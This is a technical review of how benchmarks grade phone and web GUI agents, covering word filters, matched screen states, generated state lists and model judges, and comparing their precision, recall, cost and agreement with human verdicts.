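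In the Deliveroo Level 3 task, an agent that adds only one small portion of fries and opens the basket will have the same two components on screen as a successful agent. The filter can detect that an agent never reached the basket, but the judge has to count the portions.

### Words that a successful run may not display

An annotator can make accidental matches less likely by choosing words from the app's response instead of the instruction. "Guest" in the Airbnb task may be an example, because an agent is unlikely to type it into a search bar. But these words depend on the app's wording. If Airbnb showed "1 adult" or "1 traveler" for the same search, every correct run would fail. If Deliveroo replaced "order" with "basket" on the final page of the Level 3 task, the filter would reject runs in which the agent had added the right fries. GPT-4o would recognize these synonyms, but the filter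 would reject the runs before GPT-4o could grade them.

OCR errors have the same effect. The program might read "wembley" as "wernbley", or miss small text printed over a photograph. A narrow search bar can cut "gaming headset" short, and a pop-up can cover a word. Shorter components are safer. For example, "mcdonald" still matches if the program misreads the apostrophe in "McDonald's", provided it searches inside words.

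Each added component gives the filter another chance to reject a successful run. If the filter finds each of four words on 99% of successful runs, and the misses are independent, it passes only 96.1% of those runs. To pass 98%, it would have to find each word about 99.5% of the time. The backward search reduces this risk when the same words stay on the screen for several steps, because the OCR program gets more than one chance to read them. It doesn't help when a label has changed, because the required wording is then missing from every screenshot.

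A single outdated component can lower an agent's score by at most 0.67 percentage points, because SPA-Bench has 150 single-app tasks in each language. Only agents that would have completed the task lose points, so the error narrows their lead over agents that would have failed. The error is fairly easy to notice because no agent gets past the filter on that task. A component that is missing on only one valid route is harder to find, since agents that take other routes still pass and the rejected runs look like ordinary failures. A tester who uses SPA-Bench with newer versions of the apps would need to repeat the annotators' validation and look through some of the rejected runs.

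## SPA-Bench: measured savings and accuracy

Chen and colleagues ran their pipeline with and without the word filter and compared its verdicts with human ones. They graded runs by AppAgent and M3A on the English single-app tasks, and by CogAgent and MobileAgentV2 on the Chinese ones. CogAgent is a fine-tuned model with 18 billion parameters, while the other three agents use GPT-4o. Each language has 150 single-app tasks, so there were 300 runs per language if people graded every run by both agents.

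The filter reduced the number of judge calls by 31.3% in English and 67.0% in Chinese. With the best judge settings, the two stages together had an F1 of 0.926 in English and 0.884 in Chinese. Removing the filter lowered F1 by only 0.006 in English but by 0.113 in Chinese.

### Accuracy in the six judge settings

The judge either answered with only a verdict or added a brief reason, and it received the agent's actions as text, as labels on the screenshots, or not at all. The F1 scores for all six combinations were:

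| Judge setting | English, filter and judge | English, judge alone | Chinese, filter and judge | Chinese, judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result only, no actions | 0.911 | 0.908 | 0.879 | 0.803 |
| Reason and result, no actions | 0.922 | 0.889 | 0.857 | 0.755 |
| Result only, text actions | 0.919 | 0.903 | 0.883 | 0.791 |
| Reason and result, text actions | 0.903 | 0.863 | 0.884 | 0.771 |
| Result only, image actions | 0.926 | 0.920 | 0.872 | 0.779 |
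| Reason and result, image actions | 0.915 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.735 |

Chen and colleagues print each score with a negative number in brackets. The judge-alone columns here add the two, taking the bracketed number as the change in score when the filter is removed. The caption describes the scores as those of the model judge "(without key component matching)", which could instead mean that the main figures come from the judge alone. That reading doesn't fit the paper's text, where they give 0.926 and 0.884 as the scores of the whole pipeline and report that the filter improved F1, particularly in Chinese.

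On this reading, the filter raised F1 in every setting, by 0.003 to 0.050 in English and by 0.076 to 0.129 in Chinese. The choice of prompt also mattered less with the filter. In Chinese, the F1 gap between the best and worst settings was 0.068 without the filter and 0.027 with it.

Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between asking the judge for a verdict alone and asking for a verdict with a reason. The scores with the filter fit that finding, but without the filter, the judge scored 0.019 to 0.055 lower in all six comparisons when it gave a reason. The prompt may explain why reasons didn't help. It requires the explanation to begin with "I believe this task is successful/failed", so the model commits to a verdict before discussing any evidence. It is less clear why giving reasons made the verdicts worse.

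The 0.113 gain for Chinese somewhat overstates what the filter adds, because it compares the two versions in the setting that works best with the filter. Without the filter, the best setting uses no reasons and no actions and gets an F1 of 0.803. The gain over that is 0.081. In English, the same setting is best with and without the filter, so the gain remains 0.006.

With about 300 runs per language, a gain of 0.006 means roughly two fewer grading errors, which could easily be chance. The gain of 0.113 in Chinese means about 20 fewer. Chen and colleagues also chose the best settings using the same runs they report scores on, so the scores are probably a little higher than they would be on new runs.

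### Why the filter saved more calls in Chinese

The two pairs of agents differed greatly in how often they succeeded. According to the benchmark's own results, the English pair completed about 49% of its tasks and the Chinese pair about 23%. The Chinese runs therefore contained many more failures for the filter to reject. If the filter rejected no successful runs, the savings formula reduces to

saving = share of runs that failed × share of failures rejected

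In English, the filter rejected 31.3% of all runs, equivalent to about 61% of the 51% that failed. In Chinese, it rejected 67.0%, equivalent to about 87% of the 77% that failed. On this estimate, the filter had more failures to reject in Chinese and also rejected a larger share of them. Both differences contributed to the larger savings in Chinese. At the Chinese failure rate, a filter that caught only 61% of failures would have saved about 47% of the calls, roughly halfway between the two measured savings.

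These shares of failures are estimates, not measurements by Chen and colleagues. They rely on success rates that the automated pipeline produced, so the pipeline's errors affect them. If the true English success rate were 45%, the filter would have caught 57% of the failures, and if it were 53%, 67%. The estimates also assume that the filter rejected no successful runs, but this matters less. If it rejected 5% of them, it would have caught about 57% of failures in English and 86% in Chinese.

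The difference may have little to do with language, because the English and Chinese tests also used different agents. The two agents in the Chinese test completed an average of 23% of the tasks. MobileAgentV2 completed 44.0%, so CogAgent completed only a few percent. An agent that weak may seldom reach the right part of an app, which makes its failures easy to catch. AppAgent and M3A, the pair from the English test, completed 24.7% and 44.7% of the Chinese tasks. If the filter caught 87% of their failures, it would save about 57% of the judge calls on those runs. If it caught 61%, it would save about 40%.

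Some of the Chinese key components may also be harder to match by accident. One task in the shopping app Taobao asks the agent to search for a phone, read one item's reviews, save the item, and follow the shop that sells it. The only key component is "关注成功" ("followed successfully"). An agent can't put those words on the screen just by typing the search, as it can with "gaming headset". But apps often show such confirmations for only a few seconds, and if the screenshot doesn't show the message, the filter will reject a successful run.

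Stronger agents would reduce the savings in both languages. M3A with GPT-5-mini succeeded in 76% of its 67 runs on SPA-Bench tasks in the collection that Wang and colleagues graded by hand. A filter that caught 61% to 87% of the failures would save only 15% to 21% of the judge calls on those runs.

### From saved calls to saved money

Chen and colleagues report a reduction in "evaluation times", which could mean the number of judge calls or the time they take. The number of calls is more likely, because they give the same reduction for all six settings. The filter rejects the same runs whichever prompt the judge uses, but the time per call would vary with the length of the prompt and the answer.

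SPA-Bench does not report how much money the filter saved. The percentage saved on judging costs could be larger than the percentage of judge calls avoided, because failed runs are often long. On the Chinese tasks, MobileAgentV2's successful runs took on average 1.28 times as many steps as a person needed, but 48.7% of its runs reached the step limit, which was twice the human number. A run that reaches the limit has over 50% more steps than a typical success on the same task, so it costs more to judge.

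Chen and colleagues also did not report how long it took to write the key components. Writing them is unlikely to have saved money in this test. With two runs per task, the filter saved an average of 0.6 judge calls per English task and 1.3 per Chinese task. To break even at one cent per call, choosing and checking the key components would have had to cost about one cent per task.

### What the scores reveal about the filter's mistakes

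Chen and colleagues didn't count how many successful runs the filter rejected, and they give F1 without its two parts, precision and recall. Even so, F1 limits how many successes the filter can have lost. Precision can't exceed 100%, so recall must be at least

F1 / (2 − F1)

which is 86% in English and 79% in Chinese. Every success that the two stages accepted had to pass the filter, so the filter passed at least these shares of the successful runs. It probably passed considerably more. The limit assumes that the judge made no mistakes at all, and any error by the judge leaves less room for errors by the filter.

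The gain in F1 also puts a minimum on how often GPT-4o accepted failed runs when it graded alone. If GPT-4o gave each run the same verdict with or without the filter, then to raise F1 from 0.771 to 0.884 in Chinese, the filter must have removed at least one false acceptance for every three runs that GPT-4o correctly accepted. So at least about a quarter of the Chinese runs that GPT-4o accepted alone in that setting were failures. In English, the filter must have removed at least one false acceptance for about every 70 correct ones.

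These scores also offer a rough test of whether the filter and the judge make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, the filter would remove the same share of the judge's false acceptances as of failures in general, or about 61% in English and 87% in Chinese. From the definition of F1,

false acceptances per true success = recall × (2/F1 − 1) − 1

Suppose that the judge, GPT-4o, recognized 95% of successes and that the filter rejected none of them. Adding the filter then reduced false acceptances per true success from 0.115 to 0.102 in English, a drop of only 12%, and by 61% in Chinese. Both drops are smaller than they would be if the filter and the judge erred independently. Under these assumptions, GPT-4o would have rejected most of the English runs that the filter rejected anyway, such as runs that never reached the right page.

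But the result depends heavily on the judge's recall. The scores fit independent errors if the judge recognized about 87% of successes in English and 83% in Chinese, which is also possible because the prompt tells GPT-4o to be strict. Separate figures for precision and recall would settle the question.

Chen and colleagues attribute the larger gain in Chinese to the model judge's difficulty with those tasks. The low success rate on Chinese tasks also contributes, because a judge that accepts a fixed share of failed runs makes more false acceptances when more runs fail. With result-only answers and image actions, the judge alone had an F1 of 0.920 in English and 0.779 in Chinese. If its recall in English was 95%, it accepted about 11% of the failed runs, and a judge with the same two rates would have an F1 of about 0.82 on the Chinese runs. If its recall in English was 90%, the Chinese F1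 would be 0.86. The difference in success rates could therefore account for roughly 40% to 70% of the gap, and the judge's difficulty with Chinese apps could account for the rest.

This test used only GPT-4o as the judge, so the gains may not apply to newer models. Wang and colleagues tested SPA-Bench's judge prompt with five newer models on agent runs from six benchmarks, and its accuracy ranged from 80.1% to 90.6%. However, they left out the filter because only SPA-Bench's own tasks have key components.

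### Grading tasks that span several apps

The 40 cross-app tasks have no key components, so their grading pipeline uses models throughout. In one English task, the agent has to look up the date of the next Winter Olympics opening ceremony in Chrome and set a reminder for it in Calendar.

Before any grading, a model divides each task into subtasks, and people review the result. Each subtask belongs to one app, and neighboring subtasks must use different apps. The model also notes any information that one subtask has to pass to a later one. The Olympics task would become a Chrome subtask that produces a date and a Calendar subtask that needs it. Grading then takes place in two stages:

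1. A model receives the ordered list of apps and all the screenshots, and divides the run into one segment per app. If an app is missing or the order is wrong, the run fails.
2. The judge grades the first subtask using only the screenshots from its segment. If it succeeded, another model summarizes any information that later subtasks need, and the judge moves on to the next one. The run fails at the first unsuccessful subtask and succeeds only if all of them pass.

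This is also coarse-to-fine grading, but the coarse check takes more computation than a word search because a model has to examine the whole run. Stopping early saves model calls. If the agent never opened Calendar, grading takes one call. A successful run takes four: one to divide the screenshots, one to grade the search, one to summarize the date and one to grade the reminder.

The fixed order of apps can cause false rejections. Another task asks the agent to turn on Data Saver in Settings and then set an alarm for 6:00 AM in Clock. Neither step depends on the other, and the guidelines for SPA-Bench's single-app judge allow independent subtasks in any order. But if the agent sets the alarm first, the apps no longer match the listed order, and the run can fail before the judge evaluates either result. In a shopping task, the agent must compare the price of a board game on Amazon and Temu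 and put the cheaper one in the cart. The agent may need to return to Amazon at the end, depending on the prices that day, so no single list of apps fits every successful run.

Grading through a longer chain of decisions also rejects more successful runs. If the model divides 95% of successful runs correctly and the judge recognizes each completed subtask 95% of the time, a successful two-app run has an 86% chance of passing, assuming independent errors. For a three-app run, the chance falls to 81%. False acceptances also become less likely, because every subtask has to pass.

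Chen and colleagues compared this pipeline's verdicts with human ones for four agents in English (M3A, T3A, Auto-UI and OdysseyAgent) and four in Chinese (AppAgent, MobileAgent, MobileAgentV2 and CogAgent). F1 was 0.833 in English and 0.857 in Chinese, lower than on the single-app tasks. Over 90% of the runs were true negatives, meaning failures that the pipeline correctly rejected, so a grader that rejected every run would also have been over 90% accurate.

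F1 ignores true negatives, so these scores depend on too few runs for the difference between the languages to mean anything. There are 20 cross-app tasks per language, which makes 80 runs per language if each of the four agents attempted every task once. In that case, at most seven English runs were anything other than true negatives, and an F1 of 0.833 must come from five correct acceptances and two errors. One more error would have lowered the score to 0.769. The Chinese score corresponds to three correct acceptances and one error, or to six and two if the 90% figure covers both languages together.

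Chen and colleagues also found that false acceptances and false rejections occurred at similar rates for each agent, and concluded that the pipeline still reflects each agent's performance. But with three or four errors spread over eight agents, the similarity could be a coincidence, and it might not hold for agents that succeed more often.

### Open-ended tasks

Some single-app tasks also have no fixed final screen, because the instruction leaves the agent free to choose what to do. An annotator can't list words that every successful run will display, so Chen and colleagues tested the judge without the filter on ten tasks of this kind. Compared with human verdicts, the results for the 70 runs were:

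| | Graded as success | Graded as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Really succeeded (24) | 22 | 2 |
| Really failed (46) | 2 | 44 |

Precision, recall and F1 are all 91.7%, close to the judge's best score on the English single-app tasks without the filter. The judge got four verdicts wrong but accepted as many runs as actually succeeded, so the overall success rate it reported was correct. The sample is small, however. The judge recognized 22 of 24 successes, which gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of about 74% to 98%. The interval would be wider if it accounted for several runs attempting the same task.

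A filter could improve little on these counts. Even a perfect one could remove only the two false acceptances, which would raise F1 to 0.957. A filter that removed both but also rejected one of the 22 successes the judge had accepted would bring F1 to 0.933. If it rejected two, F1 would be 0.909, below the judge alone. A perfect filter would still have avoided 46 of the 70 judge calls, but an annotator would have had to find words that fit every acceptable outcome.

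## Grading by matched screen states: LlamaTouch, AutoEval and A3

In SPA-Bench, a run that matches the required words must still pass the judge. A program can grade runs by matching alone if the key elements describe the finished task closely enough. *LlamaTouch* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) grades 496 tasks in 57 Android apps this way. People mark the "essential states" of each task on a recorded run, and a new run succeeds only if it matches all of them in order.

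### Marking and matching essential states

Six of the paper's authors annotated the tasks. An annotator completed each task in the simplest way while a recorder saved the screenshots, the actions and the view hierarchy, including each component's text, type and state. The recorder also saved the name of the current activity, Android's term for a screen or group of screens within an app. An annotation tool then drew numbered boxes around the components, and the annotator picked the ones that show the task is done.

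The recording for "Empty the shopping cart on bestbuy" has five taps. On its last screen, the annotator marked the message "Your cart is empty" and a text box that identifies the page as the cart. Across all tasks, the annotators marked 1,379 states:

| What the program checks | Number of states |
|---|---|
| A component is identical to the marked one | 698 |
| The activity is the same | 490 |
| The agent tapped a particular component | 98 |
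| A text box has similar content | 51 |
| The whole screen has similar content | 31 |
| An app is installed or no longer installed | 10 |
| The agent typed a particular text | 1 |

To grade a new run, the program goes through the task's essential states in order:

1. It looks for a screen in the run that shows the same page as the annotated screen. The activity names must match. Some apps use one activity for several pages, so the program can also compare the screens' contents. It simplifies both view hierarchies, converts them into vectors that represent their meaning, and requires a similarity above 0.85.
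2. On that screen, it looks for the marked component. In an exact match, all attributes must agree, including the text and whether the component is selected. A fuzzy match on a text box accepts similar wording, such as "Excel" for "Microsoft Excel".
3. If the state is an action, the program compares which component the agent tapped, not the coordinates, so a tap anywhere on the right button counts.
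4. If the state concerns an installed app, the program checks the list of apps on the device at the end of the run.

Unlike a word search, the program can check whether a switch is on, and an annotator can require that a component be absent. In 441 of the 496 tasks, all the states are on one screen, so their order rarely matters.

### Agreement with human verdicts

Zhang and colleagues ran four agents on the tasks and had people review the results. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

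| | Graded as success | Graded as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Really succeeded (121) | 96 | 25 |
| Really failed (1,853) | 75 | 1,778 |

The average accuracy was 94.9%, but a grader that rejected every run would have reached 93.9%, because the agents rarely succeeded. Recall was 79% and precision only 56%, which gives an F1 of 0.66. Comparing the agent's actions with the recorded ones did far worse. It recognized none of the 121 successes when the sequences had to be the same, and one when extra actions were allowed in between.

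Exact matches contributed most to the program's accuracy. Without them, the program accepted 87% of all runs. Restoring only the exact component matches brought accuracy back to 88%, while removing the fuzzy matches from the full system lowered it by less than two percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues attribute false rejections to routes the annotator didn't foresee. If the task is to delete YouTube through the Play Store, the annotator might mark a tap on "Uninstall" as essential. On a phone without YouTube, that button wouldn't appear, so the grader would reject a correct run. The paper doesn't break down the 75 false acceptances. Short lists of essential states are a plausible cause, because a task has 2.8 states on average and more than a third of all states only identify the page.

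The errors also affected some agents more than others. The program recognized 94% of the successes of AppAgent, which works from screenshots, but only 74% of those of AutoDroid, which works from the view hierarchy. AutoDroid's completion rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than AppAgent's when humans graded the runs, but only 3.9 points higher when LlamaTouch did. LlamaTouch still ranked all four agents in the right order.

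The same matching could filter runs before a model judge grades them. The judge would grade only 171 of the 1,974 runs, avoiding 91% of the calls, mostly because 94% of the runs were failures. A perfect judge would remove the 75 false acceptances and raise F1 to 0.88, but the 25 successes rejected by the matching would stay rejected.

### AutoEval: a model writes the list

Before LlamaTouch can grade a task, a person has to perform it and mark the result. Sun, Hua and Xia (2025), in *AutoEval*, have a language model write the list from the task description alone. The prompt tells the model to include only states that the agent can't avoid and that are visible on the screen. For "Turn my phone to Dark theme", GPT-4o wrote three of these "substates":

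- The main page of the Settings app is visible.
- The display settings page is visible.
- The dark theme switch is visible and turned on.

Each substate describes either a page or an element on a page, and each element belongs to a page on the list. The judge has three parts. One model describes each screenshot. A second model compares the description with the remaining substates and marks each as met or uncertain. It can mark an element as met only if the element's page also counts as met. A checking step enforces these rules, with a retry if necessary, and removes the met substates before moving to the next screenshot. The run succeeds if no substate remains.

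Sun and colleagues tested this on 93 tasks from the AndroidLab benchmark. GPT-4o's lists covered 93.3% of the substates that people had written for the same tasks. The best judge, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking for the comparison, correctly judged 94.35% of the substates in an agent's runs and cost about 2.2 cents per run. The paper doesn't report the share of whole runs that it graded correctly.

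About 10% of GPT-4o's substates were optional, meaning that a successful agent could skip them. For example, one list required the name "Chen" in the search bar of the contacts app, but an agent can open Chen's page directly from the list of contacts. Another 1.6% were invalid, usually because GPT-4o had invented a page. A task counts as complete only when every substate is met, so an invented page would make every run of that task fail unless someone removed that substate. Sun and colleagues argue that invalid substates do no harm because the judge will always mark them as uncertain, but this is true only of the judge's accuracy on each substate.

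A generated list can also be too lenient. For the task of adding a website to a contact, the last substate requires the address to appear in the field on the editing page. An agent could type the address, leave without saving, and still meet every substate.

### A3: checking states through a moving window

*A3* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets the tester choose whether a person or GPT-4o writes the essential states. The benchmark has 201 tasks in 20 widely used apps. The example list for a flight search on Booking.com has seven states, including the departure city, the date and the number of adults.

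The judge receives a few consecutive screenshots at a time, along with structured data about the interface, and returns the states achieved in that window. The window then moves along the run. The run succeeds if every state on the list was achieved in at least one window. Unlike LlamaTouch, A3 does not require the states to occur in a particular order.

A state that stays on the screen appears in several windows, which gives the judge more chances both to recognize it and to credit a state by mistake. The procedure does not withdraw credit if the agent later reverses what it did, for example by changing the number of adults back to one.

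Chai and colleagues checked GPT-4o's lists for 30 tasks and found them all correct, though with a sample this small the true error rate could still be around 10%. On 50 tasks, GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with human ones 86% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 82% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 80%. The paper gives "a conservative estimate of over 92%" for a vote among the three. A majority vote would be right 92.1% of the time if the models' errors were independent, so the estimate probably assumes this, and it is conservative only if the models seldom make the same mistakes.

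In the main test, model grading agreed with people on 93.0% to 95.5% of runs, depending on the agent. The benchmark's coded checks, which cover every task, did about as well, at 93.0% to 96.0%. As in LlamaTouch, both ranges are higher because the agents were weak. The model grader accepted between 4% and 22% of each agent's runs, so most verdicts concerned failures. When Wang and colleagues tested A3's essential-state judge on a set of runs where about half had succeeded, its accuracy was 78.1% to 83.7%, depending on the backbone model.

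However, Chai and colleagues found that the coded checks were sometimes too strict. A pop-up that appeared after the agent had finished could hide the component the code checked for. An agent that opened a wrong page and then recovered could also fail the check. In *A3*, Chai, Tang and colleagues (2026) revised the benchmark, reducing it to 100 tasks and making essential states the main grading method.

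### Why requiring every state rejects more successes

As with SPA-Bench's required words, every extra item on the list is another chance to reject a successful run. The agent may have had no need to reach a state, or the judge may overlook one that the agent did reach. Let u be the chance that a successful run skips a given state, m the chance that the judge misses a state that was reached, and k the number of states. If these events are independent,

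share of successes accepted = ((1 − u) × (1 − m))^k

AutoEval's results give a rough value for m. People completed all 93 tasks, and in their runs the best judge wrongly left 5.3% of substates uncertain. The lists printed in the paper have about five substates on average. At that length, the best judge would accept only 76% of successful runs, even if no list contained an unnecessary substate. GPT-4o, which missed 10.3% of substates, would accept 58%. If a successful run also had a 2% chance of skipping each substate, the best judge would accept 69% instead of 76%.

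The real losses are probably smaller because errors cluster. If the judge fails to recognize a page, it can't credit any element on it, so several misses may affect the same run. A3's overlapping windows should also lower m.

A longer list only partly makes up for this, by preventing false acceptances of runs that went wrong early. To accept such a run, the judge would have to credit several missing states. But if the agent did everything except set the number of adults, only one state is missing, and a single mistake by the judge is enough to accept the run. Adding more states that this agent did reach hardly reduces that risk.

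The effect makes AutoEval's results for agents hard to interpret. The agent Mobile-Agent-E met 77.8% of its substates on average but completed 16 of 49 tasks. Sun and colleagues use the gap to show the benefit of detailed grading, since the substates show how far an agent got. But some of the 33 runs graded as failures may have succeeded even though the judge missed one substate or the agent didn't need it. Having people judge each whole run would show how many.

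A tester could reduce false rejections by removing optional states or, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, by storing different states for different routes. The tester could also send runs that miss only one state to a judge that examines the whole run.

### ProBench: steps that the last screen doesn't show

A shorter list can accept a wrong run if it describes only the end of the task. *ProBench*, a phone benchmark presented at AAAI 2026 by Yang, Wang and colleagues, gives the example "Buy the cheapest wireless mouse". One agent sorts the results by price and picks the first mouse. Another picks a mouse at random. Both end on a purchase page with a wireless mouse, so a grader that looks only at this page accepts both. LlamaTouch could detect the difference if the annotator marked the sorting step, but for most of its tasks the annotators marked states on only one screen.

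ProBench divides its tasks into 149 whose last screen contains all the necessary information and 68 that also depend on earlier steps, such as applying a price filter. For the 68, the judge receives the last screenshot and a written description of each action. ProBench can produce these descriptions in two ways:

- A program finds the smallest clickable component around the point that the agent tapped and copies its label from the accessibility tree. If the component has no label, the program uses its internal name, which may be something like "filter icon".
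- A model compares the screenshots before and after the tap and summarizes what the agent did.

This removes the need for a list of states, so it also avoids the errors that Yang and colleagues expect when a model breaks up a task, as in A3. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, verdicts were correct on 96.0% of the tasks that depend only on the last screen. On the other tasks, they were correct 89.7% of the time with copied labels and 94.1% with model summaries. These percentages fit 61 and 64 correct verdicts on 68 tasks, so the difference may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues don't report how the judge did on these tasks without descriptions, so we can't tell how much the descriptions help.

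Whether an agent must sort the results is also debatable. The task is to find the cheapest mouse, and an agent that reads every price and chooses correctly has done that, but a grader that requires sorting would reject the run. When the instruction includes applying a filter, that step is part of the task.

ProBench also has a first check that doesn't need a judge, although Yang and colleagues don't describe it as a filter. A run counts as a failure if the agent never signals that it has finished, and the benchmark stops an agent that repeats the same action five times. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, 90% of failures were of this kind, so only about 100 of 217 runs needed a judge. The check can reject completed work. In one run, an agent had to find three-bedroom apartments in New York City. It applied the bedroom filter correctly but didn't recognize that it was done, and kept reopening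 the filter until the run failed. A grader that credits success in the middle of a run might have accepted this one.

### Annotation, app updates and interface data

The systems differ in what someone has to prepare for each task and in what the grader needs from the phone:

| System | Preparation for each task | Data needed from the run | Main risk when an app changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-Bench's filter | A person lists a few words | Screenshots | A required word changes |
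| LlamaTouch | A person records a run and marks states | View hierarchy, activity names, actions and installed apps | A marked component or activity changes |
| AutoEval | A model writes substates | Screenshots | The model expects a page that no longer exists |
| A3, essential states | A person or a model writes states | Screenshots and interface data | A listed state no longer applies |
| ProBench | No list of states | Last screenshot and actions, with the accessibility tree or earlier screenshots | A button has no useful label, if the program copies labels |

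These methods all take less work than writing code to inspect an app's data. Im, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *Modular and Multi-Path-Aware Offline Benchmarking for Mobile GUI Agents*, counted 17,458 lines of code for AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, or about 150 per task. They also warn that app updates, advertisements and pop-ups can make stored checkpoints obsolete.

App updates probably affect LlamaTouch the most, because an exact match compares every attribute of a component, not only its text. Model judges tolerate new wording. If an update invalidates a generated list, a tester can have a model write a new one in seconds, but the model may still rely on what it learned about the app's old version.

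Access to interface data limits which apps a tester can include. LlamaTouch can't grade web-based apps that lack a view hierarchy, though Zhang and colleagues consider these a small minority. *AndroidLens* (2025), a benchmark with Chinese and English tasks, reports that many of its commercial apps don't permit access to their layout data. It tests only agents that work from screenshots and uses GPT-4o to judge whether an agent reached each milestone.

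Annotating a task for LlamaTouch, like writing a list of required words, saves money only if the tester runs the task enough times. If recording and marking the task costs one dollar, LlamaTouch becomes cheaper than AutoEval's judge after about 45 runs. At five dollars, it takes about 220 runs. If the app is updated before then, the tester may have to pay for the annotation again.

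## AgentRewardBench: fixed rules against model judges on web tasks

Web benchmarks also come with rules that compare a run with stored answers or page states. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such rules and 12 model judges agree with people. Its 1,302 runs come from the benchmarks WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench, WorkArena and WorkArena++. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen2.5-VL. An expert reviewed each run and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, caused side effects or repeated actions needlessly. The experts agreed with one another 89.3% of the time. The benchmark's own judge prompt has a model answer the same three questions in a single call. Wang and colleagues later adapted this prompt to phone runs.

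### How the rules decide

*WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious web tasks, uses the same kinds of rules as WebArena:

- An exact match requires the agent's answer to be identical to the stored one.
- An inclusion match requires the stored answer to appear somewhere in the agent's answer.
- A fuzzy match asks a language model whether the two answers mean the same thing.
- A URL match compares the address of the final page with the expected one.
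- A page check reads particular elements of the page after the run and compares them with the expected values.

Suppose an agent has to find how many reviews a product has, and the stored answer is "13". If the agent replies "thirteen", it is right, but the exact match and the inclusion match both reject the run. An inclusion match that counts text inside longer strings would accept the wrong answer "113".

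Developers have tried several fixes. *TimeWarp* (2026), another web benchmark, keeps the rules but first removes differences in case, accents and punctuation. It also converts spelled-out numbers and matches only whole words, which would correct both errors in the example. *Surfer 2* (2025) instead replaces WebArena's string matching with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. WebArena-Verified keeps deterministic rules but uses audited tasks and reference answers, as *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains.

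### Rules miss successes and judges accept failures

Lù and colleagues compared the verdicts with the experts' labels. These are the overall results for the rules and some of the judges:

| Grader | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 0.671 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% | 0.759 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% | 0.747 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% | 0.750 |
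| NNetNav's judge | 52.5% | 82.4% | 0.641 |

The rules missed 44% of the successful runs, but only about one in six of the runs they accepted had failed. No judge exceeded 70% precision, so at least three in ten of the runs each judge accepted were failures. GPT-4o has a higher F1 than the rules, but in training it would reward more than three times as many failures. No judge was best on all five benchmarks.

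The experts' labels may be too lenient. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) rechecked 30 runs that had ended within the step limit and been labeled successes by the experts, and considered eight of them failures. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose a mattress pictured in a mobile screenshot. With only 30 runs checked, the true share of success labels they would reject could be anywhere from about 12% to 46%.

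If 27% of the runs labeled as successes were really failures, and the rules had rejected all of them, the rules' recall would be 76% instead of 56%. The judges' precision would fall if they had accepted any of those runs. Labeling errors may therefore explain part of the gap between the rules and the judges.

### Newer judges are stricter

The judges in the table are models from 2025 or earlier. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested newer ones on 292 AgentRewardBench runs from WebArena, WorkArena and VisualWebArena. The judges received the goal, the agent's steps and a text version of the final page, without screenshots. They returned a probability of success, and a run counted as accepted at 0.5 or higher. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

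| Judge | Successes accepted (of 92) | Failures accepted (of 200) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 50 | 6 | 89.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 60 | 14 | 81.1% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 58 | 17 | 77.3% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 4 | 88.9% | 34.8% |

The runs and inputs differ from those in the original test, so the two tables aren't directly comparable. Still, all four newer judges exceeded 70% precision, and Opus 5.5 had about the same recall as the rules in the original test. WebJudge, which splits judging into steps, also exceeded 70% on AgentRewardBench.

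Opus 5.5 separates successes from failures well, despite its low recall at a threshold of 0.5. Given a random successful run and a random failed one, it assigns the successful run the higher probability about 93% of the time, compared with 87% for Haiku 5.5. A tester could lower the threshold to accept more successful runs, but would also accept more failed ones.

Rosset and colleagues saw the same shift toward strictness when they changed only the judge's model. On 140 other web runs, the judge from the WebVoyager benchmark accepted 45% of failed runs with GPT-4o and 10% with GPT-5.2, but the share of successful runs it rejected rose from 24% to 44%. With a judge this strict, a filter has few false acceptances to remove.

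### The same rules in two orders

A tester can use the rules as a filter, as in SPA-Bench, or to accept runs early. With early acceptance, a run that satisfies the rules immediately counts as a success, and the judge decides the rest.

Consider 100 runs of which 32 succeeded, roughly the share in Subramanian's sample. Suppose the rules and the GPT-4o judge accept the same shares of successes and failures as their precision and recall in AgentRewardBench imply. The rules then accept 55.9% of successes and 5.1% of failures, and GPT-4o accepts 83.1% and 16.9%. If their errors are independent and the rules cost nothing to run, the results are:

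| Method | Judge calls | Correct acceptances | False acceptances | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0 | 17.9 | 3.5 | 83.8% | 55.9% | 0.671 |
| GPT-4o alone | 100 | 26.6 | 11.5 | 69.8% | 83.1% | 0.759 |
| Rules as a filter, then GPT-4o | 21 | 14.9 | 0.6 | 96.2% | 46.5% | 0.627 |
| Rules accept early, then GPT-4o | 79 | 29.6 | 14.4 | 67.3% | 92.5% | 0.779 |

When used as a filter, the rules discard 14 of the 32 successes before they reach GPT-4o. Almost every run that passes is a real success, but F1 is lower than for either grader alone, and recall can't exceed 55.9% with any judge. Early acceptance recovers three successes that GPT-4o would have missed, but it also adds three false acceptances.

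The independence assumption matters here too. At the other extreme, if GPT-4o accepts every run that the rules accept, the filter order gives exactly the rules' verdicts, and its 21 judge calls change nothing. Early acceptance gives exactly GPT-4o's verdicts with 21 fewer calls than using GPT-4o alone.

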